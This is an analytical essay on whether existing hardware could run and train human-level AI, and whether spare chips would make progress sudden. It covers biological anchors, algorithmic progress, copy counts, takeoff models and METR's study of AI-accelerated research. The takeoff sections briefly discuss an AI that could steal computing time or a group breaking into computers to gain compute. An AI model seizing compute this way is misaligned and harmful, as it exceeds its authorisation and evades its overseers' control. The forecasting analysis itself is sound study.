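The evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for writing, programming and much of mathematics now comes from existing AI programs as well as from biology. These programs already do a large part of this work at a hundredth of that rate or less, although training them took vastly more computation. It would be surprising if the same tasks needed 10^17 FLOP/s. But F has to cover every cognitive task, and nobody has shown that lasting learning or skilled movement would fit within the remaining compute. A system that had to update its own weights as it worked would also lose much of the saving from batching, and memory could limit the number of copies long before arithmetic did.

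## Running a system and creating one

Premise 4 of the overhang argument is that people can create a human-level program with existing hardware. Estimates of the brain's computation cover only what it takes to run such a program. One way to extend them to training is to estimate how much computation a brain does while a person grows up.

### A lifetime of computation

A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to develop from a newborn into an adult at their most productive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied this by a brain estimate:

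*10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP*

That is a small amount of computation by current standards. 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a realistic rate for training, would do it in 29 days. Renting them would cost about $4 million at the highest price that Anthropic may be paying for Colossus 1.

The lifetime total is as uncertain as the brain estimate. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^30 FLOP, which would occupy the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents for a year and a half.

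Developers first trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP several years ago. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running it, so anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can calculate the total. OpenAI has not published these numbers for GPT-4, so the table uses an outside estimate.

| System | Date | Training compute, FLOP | Brain lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP |
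|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | About 20 |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 2025 | Probably over 10^26 | Over 100 |

None of the systems trained with near 10^24 FLOP came close to matching a person across the full range of tasks. AlphaStar could beat nearly everyone at the strategy game StarCraft II but could do nothing else. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often got simple arithmetic wrong. PaLM could explain jokes and solved a little over half of a standard set of primary-school maths problems. GPT-4 passed a mock bar exam but tended to lose track during tasks that would take a person hours. Training runs of this size are becoming routine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have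 trained between 103 and 306 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough with the methods of 2022. It might be enough with better methods, since a child learns with that much if the brain estimate is right. Children also learn from far less experience than AI systems do. By Cotra's calculation, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training data, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. But GPT-3 did only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each second a person would take to read the text, roughly 300 times less than the brain estimate of 10^15.

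A newborn also starts with a brain shaped by natural selection. That brain learns quickly, and it may already have a feel for faces, the edges of objects and the structure of language. The lifetime figure leaves out the computation needed to find this starting point.

### Biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model (the TAI of her title) using the methods of 2020, or ones that researchers could develop within a few years. Such a model would have an enormous economic effect, for example by raising world growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. It could do this without matching people at every task, so transformative AI is not quite the same as human-level AI. Each of her six hypotheses starts from a biological quantity, the "anchor", and adjusts it for how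 well engineers do compared with nature.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10^27, because models already needed more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Researchers might also have to use computation to replace what babies are born with. She also cited a brief comparison by Christiano, in which human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

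Cotra then pointed out that AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, and that many companies could have paid hundreds of times more for a training run. If that had been enough for a transformative model, she argued, somebody would probably have built one, or at least something much more profitable than the AI of 2020. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, which moved the median for this anchor to about 10^28.

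**The neural-network anchors** start from the size of a trained model instead of the length of a life:

*training FLOP = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per example × number of examples*

Cotra assumed that the model would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central brain estimate, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The number of training examples needed grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters. She was most uncertain about the seconds per example, which she called the "effective horizon length". This is how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well, which is less than a second for guessing the next word but may be years for running a business.

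She split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. The resulting estimates are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. Even the lowest is enough to run the model for 10^15 seconds, or a million human lifetimes.

**The genome anchor** uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, so evolution produced a short set of instructions for growing a large brain, and researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could quickly design anything so compact. She preferred to treat the genome's size as a hint that models need relatively few of the long examples that take a lot of computation.

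**The evolution anchor** covers the cost of the entire search, by adding up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Small animals are so numerous that Cotra treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm:

*10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP*

The table gives Cotra's medians and the probability she assigned to each hypothesis. The last column shows how long 50 million H100s would take at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

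| Anchor | How it treats evolution's work | FLOP, 2020 methods | Probability | Time on the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Researchers can replace it cheaply | 10^28 | 5% | 6 days |
| Neural network, short horizon | Short tasks teach most of what is needed | 10^31 | 20% | 16 years |
| Genome | Training has to find something as compact as a genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 5,000 years |
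| Neural network, medium horizon | Shortcuts replace much of the slow learning | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 50,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | Training must include experience that lasts months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 160 million years |
| Evolution | Training costs as much as the original search | 10^41 | 10% | 160 billion years |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little. Cotra thought this unlikely because engineers already do much better than evolution at some tasks. By her estimate, AlphaStar learned to play a complicated strategy game with as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. Evolution also didn't optimise population sizes to save computation, and an animal's survival is a very noisy measure of how good its brain is.

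At these medians, all the chips in the world today could complete only the lifetime version within a year using the methods of 2020. Premise 4 depends on how much researchers have improved those methods since, and how much more they can improve them.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The earliest is with Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010.

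Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how either would use computation to think, and Yudkowsky believes the comparison in FLOP looks reasonable only because of this ignorance. The same objection applies to estimates based on evolution, because researchers don't search for designs the way natural selection does.

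Yudkowsky argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He was confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One reason, again, was that chips are much faster than neurons. A machine that does steps quickly one after another can imitate one that does many at once, but the reverse is often impossible.

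Defenders of Cotra's report replied that the anchors are soft upper limits. If a method would work, somebody will probably have built the system by the time they can afford the computation for it, whether they use that method or one that needs less. Researchers can work differently from evolution, as long as they use computation at least as intelligently. Cotra put the chance that the long-horizon network, or something that needs less computation, would be enough at about 80 per cent. Her defenders also thought the comparison with watts was unfair. AI had steadily improved as it used more computation, and computer vision and speech recognition had begun to work as computers approached the brain's estimated speed, but nobody had found a similar pattern for electricity.

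An upper limit is useful only if the compute-intensive method would work at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that level, however large developers made them. His guess has held up poorly, since later models of the same general kind, with more training by trial and error, now prove mathematical conjectures that people could not.

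However, even a correct upper limit of 10^34 FLOP would do little to support premise 4, because existing chips can't reach it. The overhang argument depends on Yudkowsky's other claim, that better knowledge can reduce the requirement by a very large amount. He gave good reasons to believe this, but he acknowledged that nobody could say how far the requirement would fall or when.

### How the forecast has fared

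According to the 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Two years after the report, she moved her median to 2040. By early 2026, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a follow-up to that essay, attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less compute. Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition, which found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training compute than a well-known 2012 network to reach the same accuracy. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress on something as broad as transformative AI, and wrote that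 she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Later research suggested that methods instead improve faster on hard tasks, because researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements.

Cotra's forecast implied that efficiency would rise by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch AI's figures show it tripling each year. Together with longer training runs and slightly faster growth in spending, this multiplied effective compute by 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6, or by about 140,000 over five years instead of 600. John Crox, who compared the forecasts with the data, put the new figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

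The choice of anchor mattered much less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same date, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancelled out. The essay also treats the shortest horizons as refuted, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds but have not reached human level. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the time that passes in training before an attempt can be scored. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, which has a horizon of under a second, and those models can now do many jobs that take people hours. That supports the short horizon, although developers also train the models on longer tasks.

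Cotra's figures all assume the methods of 2020, so recent training runs need converting before anyone compares them with her anchors. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, it rose about 700-fold, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match one of 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above her median for the lifetime anchor. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, the same run would match about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, half the short-horizon figure. The conversion is crude, because nobody trained models that large in 2020 and gains on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Still, systems at this level do a large part of the work of programmers and mathematicians. The low anchors, to which Cotra gave a combined 25 per cent, now look much more plausible than those requiring 10^38 FLOP or more.

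### Getting more from the same computation

In December 2026 Anthropic gave unusually direct evidence of how much methods matter. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. The total includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns by trial and error, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post pointed out that the largest Claude models may have taken more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

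IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that some models took much less than 10^26 FLOP. He also thought Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may need more compute for the same result.

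If a typical Claude model of 2026 was trained with less compute than the largest runs of 2025 and could do more than the models those runs produced, the improvement must have come mostly from better methods and data.

Measuring this progress across the industry is difficult because a test can no longer separate new models once they all score nearly full marks, and older models may never have taken its replacement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many tests into one scale, giving each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score. Because some models took several of the tests, the scale can compare models that had no test in common. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold per year.

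At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to 10^24 after about two and a half years. At threefold per year, the same fall would take a little over four years. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime. Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own combined index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress in AI, with larger training runs and better data making up the rest.

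These rates describe how much compute developers need to repeat a result, whereas Premise 4 is about achieving human-level AI for the first time. Repeating a result is easier because later developers know which approach worked and can train on text written by earlier, larger models. Somebody could reproduce GPT-4 today with a small fraction of its original compute, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could have built it with that much in 2023.

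### Improvements that need large runs

Many new methods help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which dividing a model into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

This means that anyone trying to create human-level AI with a few hundred chips would miss part of the benefit of known methods, and might discard a good new idea because it did nothing in a small test. Past rates of progress may also overstate how quickly methods would improve with a fixed number of chips. Developers were enlarging their training runs throughout the period that researchers have measured, so some of the apparent improvement in methods came from having more compute to use them with.

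Davidson thinks the second effect is small if companies measure their progress often. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and the next one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3. To find the gain on fixed hardware, it should use the new methods to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5.

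The size of this correction is a guess, since companies have not published the measurements. Even if it is larger than Davidson expects, it weakens premise 4 less than it weakens the idea of a breakthrough in a garage. The existing stock of chips can easily supply 10^25 FLOP, and several companies can already use methods that help only at the scale of today's largest runs.

### The cost of finding out what works

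The final training run is only a small part of a developer's computation. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days. A company with those chips that released ten models in a year, each trained with 10^26 FLOP, would use less than a tenth of its capacity on the final training runs.

Much of the remainder serves customers, and a large part goes on experiments. Researchers need to know which of their ideas improve a model, and usually the only way to find out is to train one and see. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to describe how the two inputs combine:

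*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

By this formula, a laboratory with the same staff but a tenth of the research compute would progress about a third as fast. It would need between six and seven times as much research labour to make up the difference. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that research needs both people to come up with ideas and chips to test them. This is the kind of formula that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. With these exponents, Moravec's thousand researchers would progress about 13 times as fast as his ten if both groups had the same total computing power.

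Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, in the same article that attributes most of the recent progress to algorithms. The two statements are compatible because finding algorithms that reduce the compute needed for each training run itself takes a great deal of compute.

This weakens the overhang argument's assumption that somebody could supply the missing software while the hardware stays the same. In practice, developers have been using hardware to develop better software. The threefold and sixfold annual gains come from years in which companies also greatly increased their research compute, and nobody has observed how fast methods would improve if that compute stopped growing. The formula implies that they would keep improving at a steady rate as long as labour and compute both stayed constant. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers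 find the easier improvements first.

### What existing chips could create

Existing chips could still support much larger training runs than those behind most current models. Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, could do 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed, and it is no longer among the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single datacentre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. A tenth of the world's chips could do almost 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, nearly 200 times as much as a run of 10^26. Chips at different sites exchange data slowly, which would make it harder to use so many in one run.

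Developers would have to obtain those chips from other users, who have many of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that the leading developers will take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply.

Whether this is enough depends on how far the methods of 2026 are from human-level AI. If they would produce it with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP, existing hardware is enough for the final run and leaves plenty for experiments. If they would need 10^30, a tenth of the world's chips would take 16 years, so researchers would first have to make training about 100 times more efficient. That would take between two and a half and just over four years at recent rates, and longer if progress slows once research compute stops growing.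 If some abilities need training on examples that last months, as in Cotra's long-horizon case, even a 100-fold gain could be far too little.

Recent evidence makes the lower figures more likely than they seemed in 2020. Models trained with about 10^26 FLOP already do much of what people do at a computer, and the main abilities they lack, such as lasting learning on the job, seem to require better methods more than greater scale. Existing hardware is therefore probably enough to create a human-level system as well as run one, given several more years of research. That hardware consists of tens of millions of chips, with a substantial share running experiments, whereas the usual comparison with a brain involves a single chip.

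## Whether spare hardware would make progress sudden

Premise 5 of the overhang argument is that many copies of a human-level program could run as soon as one existed. Simple arithmetic supports this. Whether AI capability would then jump depends on what limits research, which forecasters disagree about.

### Copies on the training chips

A developer that has just trained a system already has chips to run it on. Suppose that training took 10^26 FLOP and lasted 10^7 seconds, or almost four months:

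*10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^7 seconds = 10^19 FLOP/s*

*10^19 FLOP/s ÷ 10^13 FLOP/s per copy = 1 million copies*

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 25,000 H100s could run a million copies of a human-level AI if each copy needed 10^13 FLOP/s. That figure is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation, and about three times what Kimi K2.6 needs to write 50 tokens per second. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips could run 10,000 copies, and at 10^17 they could run only 100.

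For a language model, the size of the model drops out of the sum. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running, whatever the model's size, so:

*copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)*

A model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to train in the same time, and those chips can then run as many copies of it as the original chips could of the smaller model. For a given training time, the number of copies therefore depends on the amount of training data. If each copy runs at 50 tokens per second, the chips used to train a model on about 170 trillion tokens could run a million copies, while those used to train it on 15 trillion tokens could run only 90,000.

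A 2024 forum post estimated how many copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could run on the 24,000 H100s Meta used to train it. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second when serving many users at once, so at 40 tokens per second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The writer assumed that the same ratio of copies to chips would hold for a human-level system, and concluded that the copies might together amount to a superintelligence almost as soon as training ended.

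One reply pointed out that this calculation leaves out the working memory each copy needs. If a brain-sized model had 100 trillion parameters, and each copy needed working memory equal to 1 per cent of the model's size, that would be about 1 TB per copy. A million copies would then fill the memory of more than 12 million H100s, a quarter of the world's stock. Premise 5 therefore holds, but "many" could mean anything from a hundred copies to more than a million.

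### What the copies could do together

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person working full time about 440 years. If each agent used as much hardware as one of Kimi K2.6's longest requests, together they needed about 3,300 of NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300 chips, less than 1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's model was probably larger and needed more chips.

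The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents developed it, which would still be an impressive use of many copies at once.

Mathematics suits this way of working, because agents can try many approaches side by side and a computer can check the proof. Other work includes steps that extra workers cannot shorten. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the steps can go faster and the rest cannot:

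*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ speed-up of the faster steps)*

If the steps that take up 90% of a process's time become a thousand times faster, the whole process becomes only 9.9 times faster. Building a chip factory, for example, involves mining materials and making specialised equipment, which a million copies of a program can't do instantly.

Copies could also think faster than people. The 2024 post mentioned a specialised chip system that ran one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens per second, around 80 times the pace of speech. That speed would help with long chains of reasoning, which many copies cannot divide among themselves, but it wouldn't make an experiment finish sooner.

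Another advantage is that copies with the same weights can share what they learn. A critic of the post doubted this, because training a model on one task often makes it worse at others. The critic argued that nobody could simply merge a million copies that had each learned something different. One answer was that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips whenever they train a large model. Copies could also send a central cluster short reports of anything new or difficult, and the cluster would keep training one model and send out new weights every few hours. This would suit existing chips, because copies that keep the same weights can share storage and batch their work. But identical copies would have the same blind spots, so a million of them might be less useful than a million different people.

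A million extra workers would also be a tiny addition to a human labour force of 3.5 to 4 billion. They would matter much more in a small field such as AI research. The strongest case for a jump is that the copies would work on improving AI itself.

### The case for a jump

Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* uses a simple formula, which Thorstad reproduces:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

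Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Spare hardware could lower recalcitrance, because developers could improve the system with little effort by running it on more chips. It could also raise optimisation power, because the extra copies of the system could join the research.

If a system's contribution to research is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered recalcitrance falling in proportion to 1/*I*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *I*^2, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. With Bostrom's numbers, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Nobody expects infinite intelligence, but the formula shows how progress could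 look ordinary for more than a year and then become extremely fast.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each fission led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the same multiplication had involved only neutrons released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

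Yudkowsky warned that this was an illustration and not an argument by analogy, but it shows why an overhang could matter. An AI that needs new chip factories to improve has to wait years for each round of reinvestment. One that can rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing chips, could complete a round much sooner. In his fastest scenario, the AI makes these immediate gains first, then uses its improved abilities to design better hardware.

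Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would be high came from evolution and history. The later stages of human evolution produced large gains in ability without taking ten times as long as the earlier ones. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do both. But he described the opposite case too, in which each equal gain in performance requires several times as much computation as the last, and self-improvement soon stalls. He considered it an open problem which case is correct.

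*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most direct version of the overhang scenario. Byrnes, who also made the earlier estimate that human-level AI could run on a gaming card, doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to find a method that learns more like the brain and needs a thousandth of the training compute used for the largest language models of 2022. That is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could do in about two months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

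Byrnes guesses that after this method first does something impressive, researchers would need 0 to 30 person-years of work and 0 to 2 calendar years to reach superintelligence. He expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies. Today's 50 million H100-equivalents could already run 500 million if they had enough memory and each copy needed 10^14 FLOP/s, the top of his 2023 estimate before he allowed for more efficient programs.

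This scenario doesn't depend on AI improving AI. Language models learn mainly by imitating text, which gives them useful abilities early. Byrnes's brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, as a child does. He thinks that any system that reached human level this way would soon surpass it with more training. He compares it with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without studying human games and became far better than any person.

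Critics object that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes answers that simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes come late. The human cortex also shows that there is a powerful learning method nobody understands yet. The cortex is good evidence that the method is possible, but not that the last part of the research would take only 30 person-years. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, but their recent results in mathematics count against that.

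### Earlier versions would use the spare chips

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that an inefficient version of the new method would come first. Its developers would compensate for its faults by running it on a large cluster, and might combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would probably have used far more hardware to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. The spare chips would make that system possible earlier, so less of the surplus would be left when the efficient version arrived.

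The reader also used AlphaZero to argue that progress would be slower. Going from a skilled human player to a level far beyond the best would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. How large an obstacle that is depends on how much compute the new method needs at first. If it needs only ten H100s, 300 times as many is 3,000, which many companies could rent within days. But if the first useful version needs 10^27 FLOP, or 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, 30 to 300 times as much is at least 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is more than a tenth of what the world's chips could do in 100 days. Byrnes's sudden jump therefore requires the method to be efficient from the start, or at least before anyone notices how useful it is.

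In a 2023 takeoff model published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson quantified the gradual case. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Developers can increase effective compute by improving their methods, buying better chips or spending more.

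In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows about threefold per year, and the transition takes eight years. In a fuller model with more obstacles, it takes 12 years if AI does none of the research, and five if AI takes over more of the work as it improves. When he varied all the uncertain inputs, the median length of the transition fell to about three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than ten months.

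The transitions of under a year happened mostly when the gap was small and the largest training run still used only a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could cross much of the gap by using more of them. This training overhang is substantial today, because a tenth of the world's chips could do a run nearly 200 times larger than 10^26 FLOP. On Davidson's central estimate, better methods would still have to supply a further factor of 50, which would take between two and three and a half years at the measured rates of algorithmic progress. If the whole gap is only a factor of 100, one such run could cross it.

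Reasoning models are a recent example of a new method introduced when chips were already plentiful. They do more computation for each question, so they can put spare chips to use immediately. When they arrived, progress on Epoch AI's capability index almost doubled in speed, and from October 2024 the length of software tasks that models could complete grew 40 per cent faster. These were large changes in the rate of progress, but capability did not leap overnight. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reasoning was an addition to language models, though, so this is weaker evidence about a method as different as the one Byrnes expects.

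Each improvement also brings in customers, whose use takes up chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By the time a human-level system arrives, slightly weaker systems may therefore be doing valuable work on most of the chips. Replacing those systems with the human-level one would still help, but it would add less than running it on idle chips, because the weaker systems' work would be lost.

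The possible jump in computing power depends on who makes the breakthrough. OpenAI was using about a tenth of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, so even taking over all the others would increase its computing power only about tenfold. A small group with ten H100s could in principle increase its computing power a millionfold, if it had the money or could break into other people's computers.

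### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that more hardware or more researchers would lead to an intelligence explosion. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear improvements in performance. A thousandfold surplus of hardware is about ten doublings, so on this pattern it would bring ten equal steps of improvement. Few people would say that computers' intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022.

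Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Researchers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort by the end as at the start. Bostrom's fastest case assumed that similar progress had come from roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that this is false, and that the history suggests recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) rises as technology improves.

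This is a serious objection to the formula that reaches infinity, but a weaker one to the overhang argument. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than people through repeated self-improvement. AI could suddenly do much more for the economy without that happening. Fifty million copies of a human-level AI could do 50 million jobs, even though together they would be no more intelligent than one copy.

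Progress could also come in a burst despite diminishing returns. Chip research effort took 43 years to grow 18-fold, whereas a developer with enough spare hardware might expand its research workforce by that much in a few weeks by running more copies of its AI. Sustaining the burst would be harder, because once the copies fill the available chips, the developer can add more only by making each copy more efficient or by obtaining more chips.

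### Improving software on fixed hardware

Suppose that AI systems do all the AI research and the number of chips stays the same. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A standard economic model of research gives:

*growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β*

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Since the number of copies rises with *A*, research effort does too, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates without any new chips if λ is greater than β, and slows down if β is greater. Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion is largely about which is greater.

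The calculation includes only researchers' work, but researchers also need chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, research labour has an exponent of 0.55, so with fixed compute the condition for acceleration becomes 0.55λ > β, which is much harder to meet. But better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would make the condition easier to meet.

Tadepalli's formula allows researchers to make up for any shortage of compute if there are enough of them. Economists also use formulas in which one input can replace another only up to a point. One with the same weights is:

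*software progress ∝ 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)*

The table shows how much faster progress would be under each formula if a laboratory had more research labour but no more compute.

| Increase in research labour | Tadepalli's formula | Formula with limited replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 100 times | 13 times faster | 2.2 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 45 times faster | 2.2 times faster |

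In the last column, even unlimited labour can only slightly more than double the rate of progress. The true limit could be higher or lower, because the weights and the form of the equation are both assumptions. But if the last column is right, most of the researchers in a thousandfold larger AI workforce would be waiting for chips, whereas under the other column's assumptions that workforce would do decades of work in a year.

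A developer with idle chips could use some of them for experiments, which would relax the limit. The shortage of chips in 2026 makes that difficult, because a laboratory can't test ideas on the chips it uses to run more AI researchers.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on these questions comes from Anthropic, where AI already helps with much of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up work there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively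 attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the central estimate. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

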